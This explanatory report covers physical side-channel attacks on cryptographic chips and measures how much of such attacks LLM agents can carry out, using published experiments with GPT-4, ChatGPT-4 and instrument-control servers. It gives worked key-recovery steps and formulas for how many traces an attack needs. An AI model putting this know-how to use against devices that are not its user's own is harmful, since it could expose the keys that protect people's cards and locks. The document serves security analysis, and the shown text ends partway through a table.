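# Language-model agents and side-channel attacks on cryptographic hardware

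## How physical leakage reveals a key, and what an attack requires

A cipher is a mathematical procedure that uses a secret key to turn a readable message into an unreadable one. Cryptographers judge it by how hard it is to find the key from messages and their encryptions alone. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the usual choice for embedded devices, is sound by that measure because even its shortest key has 128 bits, and nobody can try 2^128 keys. But a cipher has to run on a chip, such as one in a bank card or a door lock, and the chip takes time, draws power and emits electromagnetic radiation while it computes. Any such physical by-product that depends on secret data is called a side channel, and a side-channel attack uses it to recover the key.

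Such attacks have usually needed a person with a laboratory bench and some training in electronics, statistics and cryptography. Language models may now supply part of that expertise. An LLM agent is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that repeatedly chooses an action, runs it through software tools and reads the result. It can write analysis code, and it can operate an oscilloscope if someone has connected one. People usually also give it a toolkit of functions, libraries and documents before the task begins. Judging how much of an attack the agent carried out, and how much came from its toolkit or operator, requires knowing what an attack consists of.

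### Why a sound cipher leaks

Kocher, Jaffe and Jun (1999), in *Differential Power Analysis*, attributed side-channel vulnerabilities to cipher designers, programmers and hardware engineers not reviewing one another's work, so that each can rely on an assumption that another has broken. The cipher designer assumes that intermediate values stay inside the chip, but the chip's transistors consume power as charge moves through them, and the amount of charge depends on the data.

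A small leak can be enough, because the attacker can recover the key one byte at a time. AES treats its 128-bit key as 16 bytes, and in the first round each key byte acts on one byte of the message. A measurement taken during that round lets the attacker test guesses about a single key byte. A message and its encryption alone don't allow this, because later rounds mix the bytes thoroughly. Each of the 16 bytes has 256 possible values, so the attacker has 4,096 guesses to test in all.

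A timing attack infers a secret from differences in how long an operation takes, so in some cases an attacker needs only a clock. *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) showed how to recover a whole key this way. RSA and Diffie-Hellman, two public-key systems, raise a known number to a secret exponent. A simple program goes through the exponent's bits one by one and does an extra multiplication whenever a bit is 1. The time this multiplication takes varies slightly with the numbers involved.

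An attacker who knows the first few bits of the key can repeat the computation up to that point for every message he has timed, then work out how long the next step should take if the next bit is 1. Subtracting these predicted times from the measured totals reduces the spread among them if the guess is right and increases it if the guess is wrong. Kocher tried this on a cryptographic library of the day with 250 timings per trial. His theory predicted that the method would choose correctly about 84% of the time, and he observed 88.5%. The attacker can also detect mistakes, because after one wrong bit the later predictions no longer match the measurements.

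### From one trace to many

A chip's power draw during an operation reveals more detail than the operation's duration alone. Kocher and colleagues measured power draw by placing a small resistor in a chip's supply line and sampling the voltage across it. A trace, the series of samples recorded from a side channel during one cryptographic operation, may contain thousands of points.

Simple power analysis (SPA) means reading secret-dependent operations directly from the shape of one or a few traces. In a trace from a smart card running the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the predecessor of AES, the cipher's 16 rounds were visible to the naked eye. Magnifying the trace also revealed the clock cycle at which the program took or skipped a jump. If the jump depends on a key bit, the trace reveals that bit. The exponentiation program above has the same weakness whenever a multiplication looks different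 from a squaring in the trace.

Programmers can remove most of this leakage by avoiding branches that depend on secrets, but the data values themselves still have a much smaller effect. In one experiment, Kocher and colleagues found that a single bit changed the current by about 40 microamperes, several times less than the ordinary variation at the same instant. An attacker can detect so small an effect only by averaging many traces. Their method, differential power analysis (DPA), starts from a guess at a small part of the key. For each trace, the attacker computes what one bit inside the cipher would be under that guess. The attacker then sorts the traces into two groups by the predicted bit, averages each group and subtracts one average from the other. A wrong guess sorts the traces almost at random, so the difference is nearly flat. The right guess produces spikes at the times when the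 chip handled the bit.

Engineers now carry out this method as an exercise. Jones (2025), in *Breaking AES with an Oscilloscope*, used it against unprotected AES on a cheap training board. Recording 2,500 traces took about a minute, and the analysis recovered the whole key in about six more minutes.

A wrong key guess can also produce a spike and mislead the attacker. Brier, Clavier and Olivier (2004), in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, examined these "ghost peaks" in attacks on DES. They gave a pair of key guesses whose predictions for one output bit agree on 56 of 64 possible inputs, so sorting traces by the wrong guess still puts most of them in the correct group and produces a spike. In their tests, some ghost peaks were taller than the true one, and recording more traces did not change the order. They attributed the problem to predicting only one bit while the chip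 was handling eight at once.

Their remedy was correlation power analysis (CPA), which ranks key guesses by how well their predicted leakage correlates with many traces. It needs a leakage model, a rule that predicts the measured signal from a value inside the computation. Brier and colleagues reasoned that a chip spends energy when bits flip, and wrote

W = a · H(D ⊕ R) + b

where W is the power, D the data word that the chip now handles and R the word that was there before. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, an operation that yields a 1 wherever two bits differ, and H counts the 1 bits. The constant a is a scale factor, and b takes in noise and everything else the chip is doing. If R is zero, as on chips that clear the connecting wires between one value and the next, the rule reduces to the Hamming weight of D, its number of 1 bits. Mistakes about R are costly: one wrong bit in eight lowers the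 correlation by a quarter, and eight wrong bits reverse its sign.

### One key byte, worked through

In its first round, AES XORs each plaintext byte with a key byte and replaces the result with an entry from the S-box, a fixed public table of 256 values. The attacker knows the plaintext and wants the key byte, so the natural target is S-box(plaintext ⊕ key). The S-box makes similar key guesses easier to tell apart, because two guesses that differ in one bit lead to nearly the same predictions for its input but much more varied predictions for its output.

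The power readings in the table below are invented, but the predictions come from the real S-box. The readings represent a single instant in each of six traces. Bytes are written in hexadecimal (two characters, each from 0 to F), and the true key byte is 2B.

| Plaintext byte | Measured power | Predicted weight, guess 2B | Predicted weight, guess 00 | Predicted weight, guess 7E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
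| 00 | 29 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 11 | 23 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3C | 30 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 27 | 34 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 6A | 24 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| E1 | 28 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Correlation with power | | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

Take the first row under guess 2B. The XOR of 00 and 2B is 2B, the S-box entry for 2B is F1, and F1 in binary is 11110001, which has five 1 bits. The attacker fills the column in this way and compares it with the measured power by Pearson's correlation coefficient, which Bottinelli and Bos (2015), in *Computational Aspects of Correlation Power Analysis*, describe as the most widely used:

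r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(wᵢ − w̄) / √( Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(wᵢ − w̄)² )

Here hᵢ is the predicted weight for trace i, wᵢ is the measured power, and h̄ and w̄ are their averages. For guess 2B, the numerator is 38 and the two sums in the denominator are 20 and 82, so r = 38 / √1640 = 0.94.

A real attack does this for all 256 guesses, and it tests each guess at every sample of the trace because the attacker rarely knows in advance when the S-box result appears. The attacker then sorts the guesses by their highest correlation. Key rank is the position of the correct key when all guesses are sorted by score, with 0 being the best. The attacker can reuse the same traces to recover the other 15 bytes.

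Six traces are too few to trust, because there is a roughly even chance that at least one of the 255 wrong guesses will reach a correlation of 0.94 by luck.

### How many traces

The textbook *Power Analysis Attacks* has a section on assessing the number of traces an attack needs. The standard estimate is

n = 3 + 8 · ( z / ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) )²

where n is the number of traces and r the true correlation between the right prediction and the measured power at the leaking instant. The value z comes from the normal distribution and sets the confidence; z = 3.72 corresponds to 99.99%. The formula rests on a result of the statistician R. A. Fisher: the quantity ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), computed from n traces, varies almost normally with variance 1/(n − 3). The estimate asks that the right guess, with correlation r, stand z standard deviations clear of a wrong guess with correlation zero.

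For r = 0.52, the fraction inside the logarithm is 1.52/0.48, or 3.17, and its logarithm is 1.153. Dividing 3.72 by this gives 3.23. Squaring that gives 10.4, and multiplying by eight and adding three gives about 86 traces. For small r, the number of traces needed is proportional to 1/r². It is about 2,750 at r = 0.1 and about 277,000 at r = 0.01. Kocher had found the same rule for timing noise. If 1,000 measurements suffice when the timings vary by 10 milliseconds, adding a random delay that varies by one second raises the number to about ten million.

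The formula assumes that power rises linearly with the prediction, that the traces are independent, and that the leak occurs at the same sample in every trace. The 99.99% applies only to one wrong guess at one instant. Across 255 wrong guesses, the chance of error could reach 2.5%, and searching thousands of samples raises it further. Wrong guesses can also have nonzero correlations. When Brier and colleagues attacked an unprotected DES program on an 8-bit chip with 40 traces, the correct guesses had correlations of 87% to 92%, while the best wrong ones still reached 67% to 77%. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives only about 16 traces. It is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate for a well-aligned, unprotected target.

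Designers of protected chips try to reduce r. Mangard (2004), in *Hardware Countermeasures against DPA*, showed how to calculate, before a chip is built, how much a combination of countermeasures raises the number of traces an attack needs. Masking combines each sensitive value with fresh random data, so that no single measured value depends on the secret. Shuffling runs independent operations in random order, so that a given operation occurs at a different moment in each trace. Bottinelli and Bos note that attacks on protected targets, which a later section covers, can require many millions of traces.

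The attacker can in turn improve on the leakage model. In an overview of statistical attacks, Le, Canovas and Clédière divide them by whether the attacker has a reference device. CPA needs no reference device and assumes a rule such as the Hamming weight. A profiled attack first trains on a similar device, usually one whose key the attacker knows or can set, to learn what each value looks like in the traces. In *Machine Learning 104*, Schorn (2023) trained a neural network on public profiling data from a hardened AES program and then recovered a 128-bit key from roughly 40 to 100 attack traces, in a scenario he called simplified. An attack with so few traces requires earlier work on the reference device, and the profile has to carry over to the target.

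### The stages of an attack and the skill in each

Statistical analysis is only one part of an attack. The attacker must first get access to a device, measure its leakage, align and filter the measurements, and choose a leakage model, and must confirm the key after the analysis.

Besides having the device, the attacker must be able to make it run the cipher many times under the same key, and must know either the inputs or the outputs. On a training board, this takes one command. On a finished product, it may require opening the case and working out a communication protocol. The product may also have a counter that limits how often it can use a key, a defense that Kocher and colleagues suggested.

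Measuring leakage requires practical electronics skills. The capacitors that steady a chip's power supply also smooth out the fluctuations the attacker needs, probes pick up interference, and the recording has to start at a fixed point relative to the encryption. Training boards remove nearly all of this work because the manufacturer has already connected the target to the sampling circuit. Jones used such a board, so his seven minutes do not include the setup, on which a newcomer preparing their own hardware would probably spend most of their time.

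Aligning and filtering the traces requires signal processing. If an interrupt or a deliberate random delay shifts the S-box lookup from trace to trace, averaging blurs the signal and the correlation falls. Kocher and colleagues warned that uncorrected misalignment can add substantial noise. They also reported that several vulnerable products had passed reviews in which the analysts processed the data naively. An analysis that fails at this stage looks the same as a test of a secure device, and telling the two apart takes experience.

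The leakage model depends on how the programmer wrote the cipher and how the chip moves data. Brier and colleagues note that programmers of DES on small chips sometimes save memory by storing the outputs of two S-boxes in one byte. A model that includes only one of those outputs predicts half the bits and gets the rest wrong. In the same experiment, the reference word R turned out to be the code of the instruction that moved the data. Someone who can read machine code and data sheets finds these details sooner than someone who can only collect more traces.

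The statistical stage is the easiest to automate. Jones gives his whole analysis in eight lines of pseudocode, and CPA is hardly longer. But with millions of traces, the computation becomes an engineering problem in itself.

To confirm a candidate key, the attacker encrypts a known message with it and compares the result with the device's output. If they match, the key is right, regardless of the correlations. The statistical analysis need not recover every bit. Kocher and colleagues recovered 48 of the 56 bits of a DES key by DPA and left the last eight to exhaustive search. In the scenario Jones describes, the attacker never sees an encrypted message and so cannot make this check. Jones knew what key to expect because he had programmed it himself.

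The two classic papers on power analysis differ on how much of this needs a person. Kocher and colleagues wrote that DPA finds the leaking regions of a trace by itself, so an attack can be automated with little or no information about the target. Brier and colleagues replied, in effect, that nobody conducts such an analysis without some reverse engineering first. The two claims concern different stages. The search for a correlation is mechanical once the traces are good and the prediction is right, but getting both right takes most of the judgement. An agent that writes flawless CPA code for a prepared file of traces has therefore done the part that was already close to automatic. Certification bodies rate the rest in points for expertise, time and equipment, a score they call attack potential.

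### Leakage tests, known-key tests and blind attacks

Reports of success in this field can refer to three quite different results.

A leakage test is a statistical test of whether traces depend on the data processed. A laboratory might record one set of traces with a fixed message and another with random messages, then check whether their averages differ at any point by more than chance allows. Testers like this method because it requires no leakage model and no guess at the key. Whitnall and Oswald (2019) point out in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825* that this international standard made one such test its sole measure of vulnerability to differential attacks. But the test does not recover a key, and the traces may differ only because the chip loads a message that the attacker already knows.

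In a known-key test, the tester or the tool knows the key and checks whether the attack ranks it first. In his lecture at Graz University of Technology, Nagpal (2024) first "attacks" an AES program with a known key, so that students can compute the true intermediate values and see how well a power model fits. Researchers also need to know the key to compute its rank. Brier and colleagues used known-key tests in their experiments, after calibrating the model on their own device.

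A known-key test can overstate how well an attack works, even when the tester is honest. Someone who can see the rank of the true key can try several filters, time windows and leakage models, keep whichever works, and stop recording as soon as the rank reaches 0. An attacker in the field can't see that rank and has only a list of guesses, with one scoring slightly higher than the others. A test can accidentally give an LLM agent the same help, for instance through a toolkit function that prints the key rank after each batch of traces.

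A blind attack must find and confirm a key that is unavailable to the agent, its tools and its operator. An operator who knows the key can steer the agent toward it, even just by telling it to try again. A language model may also have memorized a published key. The byte 2B in the worked example is the first byte of the sample key printed in the AES standard. Tutorials constantly reuse that key, so a model trained on them could output all 16 bytes without using any traces. A blind test therefore requires loading a fresh random key into the device, keeping it out of every file the agent can open, and accepting a recovered key only if encrypting with it reproduces the device's output.

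## Agents that operate the measuring equipment

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to operate an instrument. Developers usually arrange this through function calling, in which the model writes the name of a function and its input values, and an ordinary program runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. If one function loads a program onto a chip and another records the chip's power draw, the model can run a power-analysis experiment from beginning to end.

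Within a year of GPT-4's release, the Black Hat Europe talk *How We Taught ChatGPT-4 to Break mbedTLS AES With Side-Channel Attacks* (2023) promised a live demonstration of GPT-4 attacking mbedTLS's AES on a small microcontroller, "with some prompt engineering". *Large Language Models in side-channel cryptanalysis* (Waligóra, 2025) reports a full experiment on the same chip, using mbedTLS and two other cipher libraries.

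### From source code to key byte

The chip was an STM32F3, a common microcontroller, attached to a ChipWhisperer, an open-source platform for power analysis. Waligóra used two OpenAI models, GPT-4-1106 from November 2023 and GPT-4o from May 2024. The targets were three free libraries that contain AES: mbedTLS and wolfSSL, which many embedded products use for secure connections, and TinyAES, a much smaller library for chips with little memory.

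He gave the models seven functions. One compiled the model's code and loaded it onto the chip, one measured running time in clock cycles, and one recorded power traces. The other four computed correlations on a graphics processor, searched for research papers, read files and ran Python code. He also supplied a library that handled communication between the computer and the chip.

In one printed run, the operator asked in one sentence for CPA of mbedTLS encryption, limited to the first key byte. The model wrote a short C program that sets up the library, loads a key and encrypts one message. The build function compiled the program and loaded it onto the chip in about a second, and the next call recorded 200 traces in 9.6 seconds. The model then had to specify what the analysis should predict, and it chose the S-box output, the usual target for this attack. The scores came back 1.8 seconds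 later, and the model reported that the key byte was 167. Building, recording and analyzing took just over 12 seconds, not counting the time the model spent writing.

In another run, the model tried to time a program that it had not yet built, then wrote code that did not compile, and corrected both errors without help. When the operator asked only whether AES in mbedTLS was vulnerable to power attacks, the model searched for papers, proposed a plan, asked whether to proceed and then carried out the attack. When asked how many traces the attack needed, the model sensibly began to narrow the number down by bisection, but both models ran out of space in their context windows before they finished.

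Waligóra used the number of examples a model needed as a rough measure of its autonomy. The examples showed how to use individual functions, but none showed a whole attack or a plan for one. With no examples, the model saw only descriptions of the functions.

| Attack | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| TinyAES encryption, by power | No examples, lookup tables supplied | No examples |
| TinyAES decryption, by power | One example, lookup tables supplied | One example |
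| mbedTLS encryption, by power | No examples, lookup tables supplied | No examples |
| mbedTLS decryption, by power | Not finished in one session | Several examples and a hint |
| wolfSSL encryption, by power | No examples, lookup tables supplied | No examples |
| wolfSSL decryption, by power | Not finished in one session | Several examples and a hint |
| Password check, by timing | One example | No examples |
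| Password check, by power | One example | No examples |

Decryption in mbedTLS and wolfSSL was the hardest case, probably because of how the libraries implement AES. Both speed it up with T-tables, which are larger lookup tables that combine the S-box with the mixing step after it. In the encryption tables, two of the four bytes in each entry are the S-box output itself, so an attacker who doesn't know about T-tables can still predict part of the data the chip handles. In the decryption tables, the mixing step multiplies the inverse S-box output by a different constant for each of the four bytes, and none of the constants is 1. An attacker who predicts only the inverse S-box output therefore matches none of the bytes and has to work out the actual table.

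GPT-4-1106 could not do this within one session, so the operator had to guide it through several. GPT-4o needed only one session, but it had several examples, and the operator told it that the code used T-tables. Someone had to know that already or learn it from the library's source code.

The table shows which attacks succeeded but not how often, because Waligóra doesn't give the number of attempts. "No examples" could describe a first try or the best of several. He attributes GPT-4o's greater independence to a larger context (the amount of text a model can take in at once), giving figures of 128,000 tokens for GPT-4o and 4,000 for the older model. The improvement probably has another cause, because OpenAI listed a context of 128,000 tokens for both models and a limit of about 4,000 on the length of a single reply.

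### What the correlations mean

For the first key byte of mbedTLS, the correct guess had a correlation of 0.52. The average over all 256 guesses was 0.27 and the lowest was 0.22. One might expect an average near zero, because a wrong guess should predict almost nothing about the power draw.

At any single sample, that is roughly what happens. With n traces, the correlation between two unrelated quantities varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, and 1/√200 is 0.07. But a trace has many samples, and the score of a guess is its highest correlation at any of them. Noise alone exceeds 0.27, in either direction, at about one sample in 10,000. Over 7,000 independent samples, the chance that this happens at least once is

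1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^7,000 ≈ 0.50

so about half of the wrong guesses would score above 0.27 by luck. Traces of several thousand samples are ordinary. Waligóra does not give the length of his, and neighboring samples resemble each other, so 7,000 is only a rough indication, but the published average looks like what noise would produce.

The right guess has to score higher than the highest-scoring wrong guess. If 255 wrong guesses each have 7,000 chances to match the power draw by luck, the highest correlation among them should be about 0.35. A correlation of 0.52 is well above that, so noise is not a plausible explanation for it. But wrong guesses can also correlate with the power draw for reasons other than noise, as Brier and colleagues found on DES. The printed output gives only the highest, lowest and average scores, so the margin over the second-highest is unknown.

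There were enough traces for this byte. The measured correlation of 0.52 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the true correlation could be as low as 0.42. The standard estimate of the number of traces needed is about 86 at 0.52 and about 140 at 0.42. Waligóra gives no figures for the other 15 bytes.

### Could a non-expert have done it?

Waligóra concludes that "a non-expert operator equipped with an LLM" can carry out such attacks on standard libraries. He did not test this with non-experts, but infers it from how little the operator had to contribute. In the printed example, however, people had contributed a good deal before the operator typed anything.

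The example is a known-key test. The supplied software passed the key to the model's program, so the analysis routine could return the true key byte and its rank, which no real attacker would see. The model's statement that the key byte was 167 and ranked first repeated these two fields. Without them, the output would give the highest score but not the guess that produced it.

This matters more for the claim about the model than for the measurement. A blind attack on this byte would very likely have worked, because a rank of 0 means that 167 had the highest correlation of all the guesses. But the model never had to decide whether a result was good enough to believe, which is easy at 0.52 and much harder when the top two guesses have almost the same correlation. The run also did not include a test encryption with a recovered key.

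The model also wrote the program it attacked, although the cipher code came from a real library. The operator could compile and load the code, choose the key and run it at will, whereas someone attacking a finished product has to make the product's own software perform the encryption. The model's program doesn't signal the recorder when encryption starts, so the supplied software must have handled that as well.

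The fast correlation routine is a smaller objection. Waligóra says the model could write correct correlation code itself, but its code was too slow for large sets of traces, so the faster version does not affect his assessment of the model. This is fair for the arithmetic, but the model passed the routine an expression for the S-box output, not for its number of 1 bits. The routine presumably converted that value into predicted power, which would mean the toolkit also supplied part of the leakage model.

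The operator's requests varied in how much they revealed about the method. To ask for correlation power analysis of the first key byte, an operator must already know that the method exists and that it works byte by byte. Asking the open-ended question of whether mbedTLS was vulnerable doesn't require that knowledge, so the model's response to it is the best support for the claim about non-experts, although the toolkit did contain a function whose description pointed to the method.

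Beginners can also use this equipment without an agent. Georgia Tech, for example, gives its students written instructions for installing the ChipWhisperer software on several operating systems. In the experiment, therefore, models quickly did what a student can do from a lab sheet, on a board built for the purpose. Those models are now more than two years old.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the whole table with a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest work is a preprint, *Autonomous LLM-Orchestrated Side-Channel Extraction Against Fully Unrolled and Masked Architectures* (Gurram, Idowu and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent directed power measurements on a CW305, a training board that carries a reconfigurable chip instead of a microcontroller. The board's AES circuit was fully unrolled, meaning that the designers had laid out all the rounds as one large block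 of logic. The power draws of the rounds therefore add together instead of appearing one after another in the trace.

Ordinary correlation power analysis (CPA) reached a correlation of only about 0.11. According to Gurram and colleagues, the agent then decided on its own to subtract a baseline measurement to cancel the activity of the other rounds, and reached peaks above 0.318 for all 16 bytes. Choosing a new measurement after a failed analysis goes further than anything in the 2025 experiment, where the standard attack worked once the prediction was right.

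Some of this is hard to judge from the abstract. It calls a correlation of 0.11 statistically insignificant but does not give the number of traces, and about 2,300 would be enough to detect a real correlation of that size. It describes comparing the measured signals with the cipher's internal state, which requires the experimenter to know that state. It reports correlations and maps of the circuit's wiring but no key checked by encryption, and it does not name the model.

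*Revisiting a Masked AES Side-Channel Attack in half a day with AI* (Gagnerot, 2026) describes a successful attack in which an expert directed a model that analyzed a public set of traces. The attack involved no bench work.

Agents can do more of the work when measurements need only software. *ProcReverser* (2026) describes agents that plan, run and adapt experiments to work out the hidden internal design of processors, with the aim of reducing the expert attention each new processor needs. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) applies agents to finding side channels in operating systems. In both cases the agent can take another measurement by running another program, whereas a power attack also needs a physical connection to the chip.

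### Connecting agents to ordinary instruments

In 2023, an experimenter who wanted a model to control an instrument had to write the connecting software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is now a common standard for such connections. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) reports that MCP came from the AI company Anthropic in late 2024 and that the major model providers had adopted it by 2026. An MCP server is a program that presents an instrument's functions in a standard form, so that any compatible model can use them.

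Manufacturers and hobbyists have written such servers for electronics benches. Saleae's product page, *Talk to your logic analyzer*, advertises a connection that lets a coding agent, Claude or Codex, start recordings and decode the messages between chips. Agents could already write a program and load it onto a device, but Saleae calls electrical measurement "the missing piece". Hobbyists had automated the earlier steps. Hettinga reports in *Claude Code to automate your Arduino/hardware development* that the electronics company Adafruit had an agent compile, upload and test code on a small board with a color sensor, and suggest fixes.

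A logic analyzer mainly records whether each wire is high or low, which can show when a device receives a command. But a power attack depends on small differences in an analog signal, which are usually measured with an oscilloscope. *oscilloscope-mcp*, a free server by masahiro-999, lets an agent control an oscilloscope over a network. The agent can set the voltage and time scales, choose what event starts a recording, and read back measurements. The developer has checked the server on only one model of oscilloscope.

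The protocol makes it easy to connect an agent, but that server is for debugging digital circuits and would need changes before it could support a power attack. Its main recording function keeps only the moments when the voltage crossed a threshold, which discards the variation that CPA uses. The server can also read the original samples for its on-screen viewer, but masahiro-999 reports that 30,000 points take about a second. At about a second per trace, the 2,500 traces that Jones recorded in about a minute would take more than 40 minutes, and 277,000 traces, the standard estimate for a correlation of 0.01, would take more than three days. Waligóra's ChipWhisperer needed about a twentieth of a second per trace.

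Bild's *BugBuster Gives AI the Tools to Debug Physical Hardware* describes an open-source board that combines several instruments and offers an agent 59 functions. The board can measure voltages, record digital signals and connect to a chip's debugging port. Its analog inputs have very fine resolution, but converters with such fine resolution are usually too slow to follow a processor from one clock cycle to the next.

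Models also make mistakes with instruments that a technician would not make. According to dos Reis and Dravid, models regularly produce well-formed commands with physically unreasonable values, such as a negative exposure time or a microscope stage tilt of 95 degrees. In their design, the server checks every value against a permitted range before anything reaches the instrument, and reports any rejected value to the model. They tested it only on a simulated electron microscope. All 120 tests that needed neither hardware nor a model passed every time, while 12 to 15 of the 15 tests that involved a model passed, depending on the run.

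Bild reports similar protections on BugBuster, where current limits and voltage confirmations are built into the functions so that the agent cannot bypass them directly. These checks protect the equipment, but they don't catch settings that are allowed yet useless, such as a recording window that closes before the encryption begins. The agent would then receive clean traces with no leakage and could easily conclude that the device was secure.

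### What a person still does at the bench

Before an agent can measure anything but a training board, a person has to find a place to measure, attach the connections and make sure that the device still runs. Even a small microcontroller can need a separate board, a low-cost ChipWhisperer and coaxial measuring lines between them, as a photograph on bedri-zija's research page shows. No one had published side-channel research on that chip before. According to bedri-zija, it is necessary to understand how the chip's built-in AES circuit leaks before choosing an attack. An agent could help with the reading this requires, but none of the published systems described here can solder the connections.

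Probe placement is easier to automate. An attacker who measures electromagnetic emission instead of current holds a small probe over the chip, and moving it slightly can greatly change the signal. *Matthias Kesenheimer's PicoGlitcher Turns a Raspberry Pi Pico Into a Python-Powered Fault Injector* mentions an experimenter, Aaron Christophel, who used a 3D printer to move an electromagnetic pulse tool across a target. The tool disturbed the chip rather than measuring it, but the printer could carry a measuring probe in the same way. An agent could then try one position after another and compare the signals. A person would still have to expose the chip, fix it in place and make sure the printer did not crush it.

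Setting up the trigger, the signal that starts each recording, may be the hardest of these jobs to hand over to an agent. On a training board, the program raises a pin just before it encrypts, and the ChipWhisperer can take its sampling clock from the target, so the same operation falls on the same sample in every recording. A finished product has no such pin, so the attacker must find another event that always comes at the same interval before the encryption, perhaps a message between two chips.

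A small error in this interval can greatly increase the number of traces an attack needs. Suppose that the leak lasts for a single sample and that the start of the recording varies uniformly over ten samples. Only one trace in ten then has the leak at any given position, so the correlation falls to about a tenth, from 0.52 to 0.052. The standard estimate of the number of traces needed rises from 86 to about 10,000. Software can often realign the traces afterwards if they contain a recognizable feature.

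Agents can already help with part of this. The server by masahiro-999 gives them access to all 15 of the oscilloscope's trigger types, although for most of them the developer has tested only switching between types, not the detailed settings. Once someone has attached the wires, an agent could try triggering on different events and keep the one that produces the most consistent traces. It would first need to know or discover when the product encrypts and which of its signals change then.

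## Reading secret operations from a single power trace

Correlation power analysis (CPA) needs many traces recorded under one key. Some RSA designs block it with exponent blinding. Before each decryption, the chip adds a random multiple of a secret number to the private exponent, which changes most of the exponent's bits but not the result, so an attacker can no longer combine traces from different runs. But a blinded exponent decrypts as well as the original, so reading one from a single trace is enough. Attackers do this with simple power analysis (SPA). Because the pattern is often visible to the naked eye, researchers have tried giving the task to a chatbot.

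### How the order of operations gives away the exponent

The simple RSA program from the first section squares a running result for every exponent bit and also multiplies it by the input x if the bit is 1. With the invented exponent 10110, which is 22 in decimal, it starts from 1 and does the following:

| Exponent bit | Operations | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | square, multiply | x |
| 0 | square | x² |
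| 1 | square, multiply | x⁵ |
| 1 | square, multiply | x¹¹ |
| 0 | square | x²² |

If squarings (S) and multiplications (M) look different in the trace, the attacker sees S M S S M S M S. An S followed by an M stands for a 1, and any other S stands for a 0. The attacker needs no leakage model and doesn't have to know the message.

One mistake can damage more than one bit. Someone who mistakes the second M for an S reads S M S S S S M S, which gives 100010. This exponent is one bit too long, and every bit after the mistake has shifted by one place. The attacker can notice the error because the number of squarings should equal the length of the exponent. Two multiplications in a row would also reveal a mistake, since the program never multiplies twice in a row.

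A 1,024-bit exponent has about 512 bits equal to 1, so the exponentiation takes around 1,536 operations. In *SPA-GPT*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2024) counted 1,535 in a trace from an STM32F429 microcontroller. Elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC), the other common public-key family, has the same weakness, with point doublings and additions in place of squarings and multiplications.

Kyber, a newer scheme designed to resist quantum computers, leaks in another way, through a routine that turns each bit of a secret message into a mask of all 0s or all 1s. The two masks have very different Hamming weights, so the bits can show up in a single trace. An attacker who reads all 256 bits has the message and can use it in further steps to recover the key.

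### Finding where each operation begins

Before labeling the operations, the attacker has to cut the trace into pieces that each contain one operation. Cutting it into equal pieces rarely works, because any error in the assumed operation length adds up along the trace. An error of 0.1% puts the cuts one and a half operations off by the end of a 1,535-operation trace. Wang and colleagues tried equal pieces on ten traces from smart cards, microcontrollers and other chips, and it failed on all of them. Cutting at peaks, with a minimum height and spacing chosen by hand, worked on six of the ten.

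SPA-GPT contains no language model, despite its name (GPT stands for "General Pulse Tailor"). It learns by trial and error where to cut a trace, and earns a higher reward when a new piece resembles earlier ones. The user supplies only the key length. Between them, a basic and an enhanced version cut all ten traces correctly. Nine took between 14 and 35 minutes, and the tenth took more than six and a half hours.

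Cutting a trace in the right places doesn't always reveal the key. In the trace that took longest, the program couldn't tell squarings from multiplications because they looked too similar. The enhanced version recovered every operation in four traces, including the RSA trace from the STM32F429, and 99.6% of the operations in an RSA trace from a smart card.

According to the notes for the public *SPA-GPT* database, the researchers filtered the traces and removed the first few operations. For one chip they also averaged ten traces into one, which an attacker could not do if the exponent changed with every run. *SPA-GPT* also assumes that the user knows where the decryption begins. It still handles whole traces, so it is a useful standard for judging a chatbot.

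### ChatGPT-4 on the same kind of task

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 on simple power analysis (SPA). They used seven real traces, from RSA, ECC and Kyber, and eighteen simulated ones, and ran each prompt ten times. Plain requests almost always failed. When prompts included expert advice on preprocessing the trace, classifying the operations and checking the answer for consistency, ChatGPT-4 solved every trace at least once. On the real traces, the best prompt succeeded 20% to 90% of the time, depending on the trace.

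The advice supplied much of what a practitioner knows and a beginner doesn't, such as that noise can hide the boundaries between operations, that an RSA trace should contain two main kinds of segment, and that some sequences are impossible. Textbooks cover all this, so it was presumably in the model's training data, but the model rarely applied it without being told. The experiment therefore shows that ChatGPT-4 could sometimes follow an expert's plan, but it doesn't show that the model could replace the expert.

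With only ten trials per prompt, the true success rates are also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 56% to nearly 100% for nine successes in ten, and 3% to 56% for two in ten.

Picking the best prompt after seeing the results makes the success rates look better than they are. Suppose four prompts each have a true success rate of 0.5. If each is tried ten times, the highest-scoring one will on average score about 0.66. It would be fairer to choose the prompt on one set of traces and measure its success rate on another.

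Requiring success only "at least once" is also generous, because a prompt that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The researchers could recognize the successful attempts because they knew the correct operations. An attacker would still have to identify the right answer among the ten, which is the hardest part of a blind attack, and would have no direct way to check any of them because a short piece of an exponent doesn't decrypt anything.

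### From 36 operations to a whole key

The claim that ChatGPT-4 recovered all the keys also depends on what counts as a key. Each submission to the model held 36 operations, which cover about 24 bits of an RSA exponent. An RSA trace of 1,535 operations would need 43 such submissions. If each one succeeds independently with probability 0.9, the chance that all 43 are right is

0.9^43 ≈ 0.011

or about 1%. The table applies the same calculation to other targets, and adds a column for a much more reliable model. The 2,048-bit entry is an estimate from the key length, and the others use the counts given by Wang and colleagues or, for Kyber, the message length.

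| Target | Operations or bits | Submissions of 36 | All right, at 0.9 each | All right, at 0.99 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber message | 256 | 8 | 43% | 92% |
| ECC, 256-bit key | 372 | 11 | 31% | 90% |
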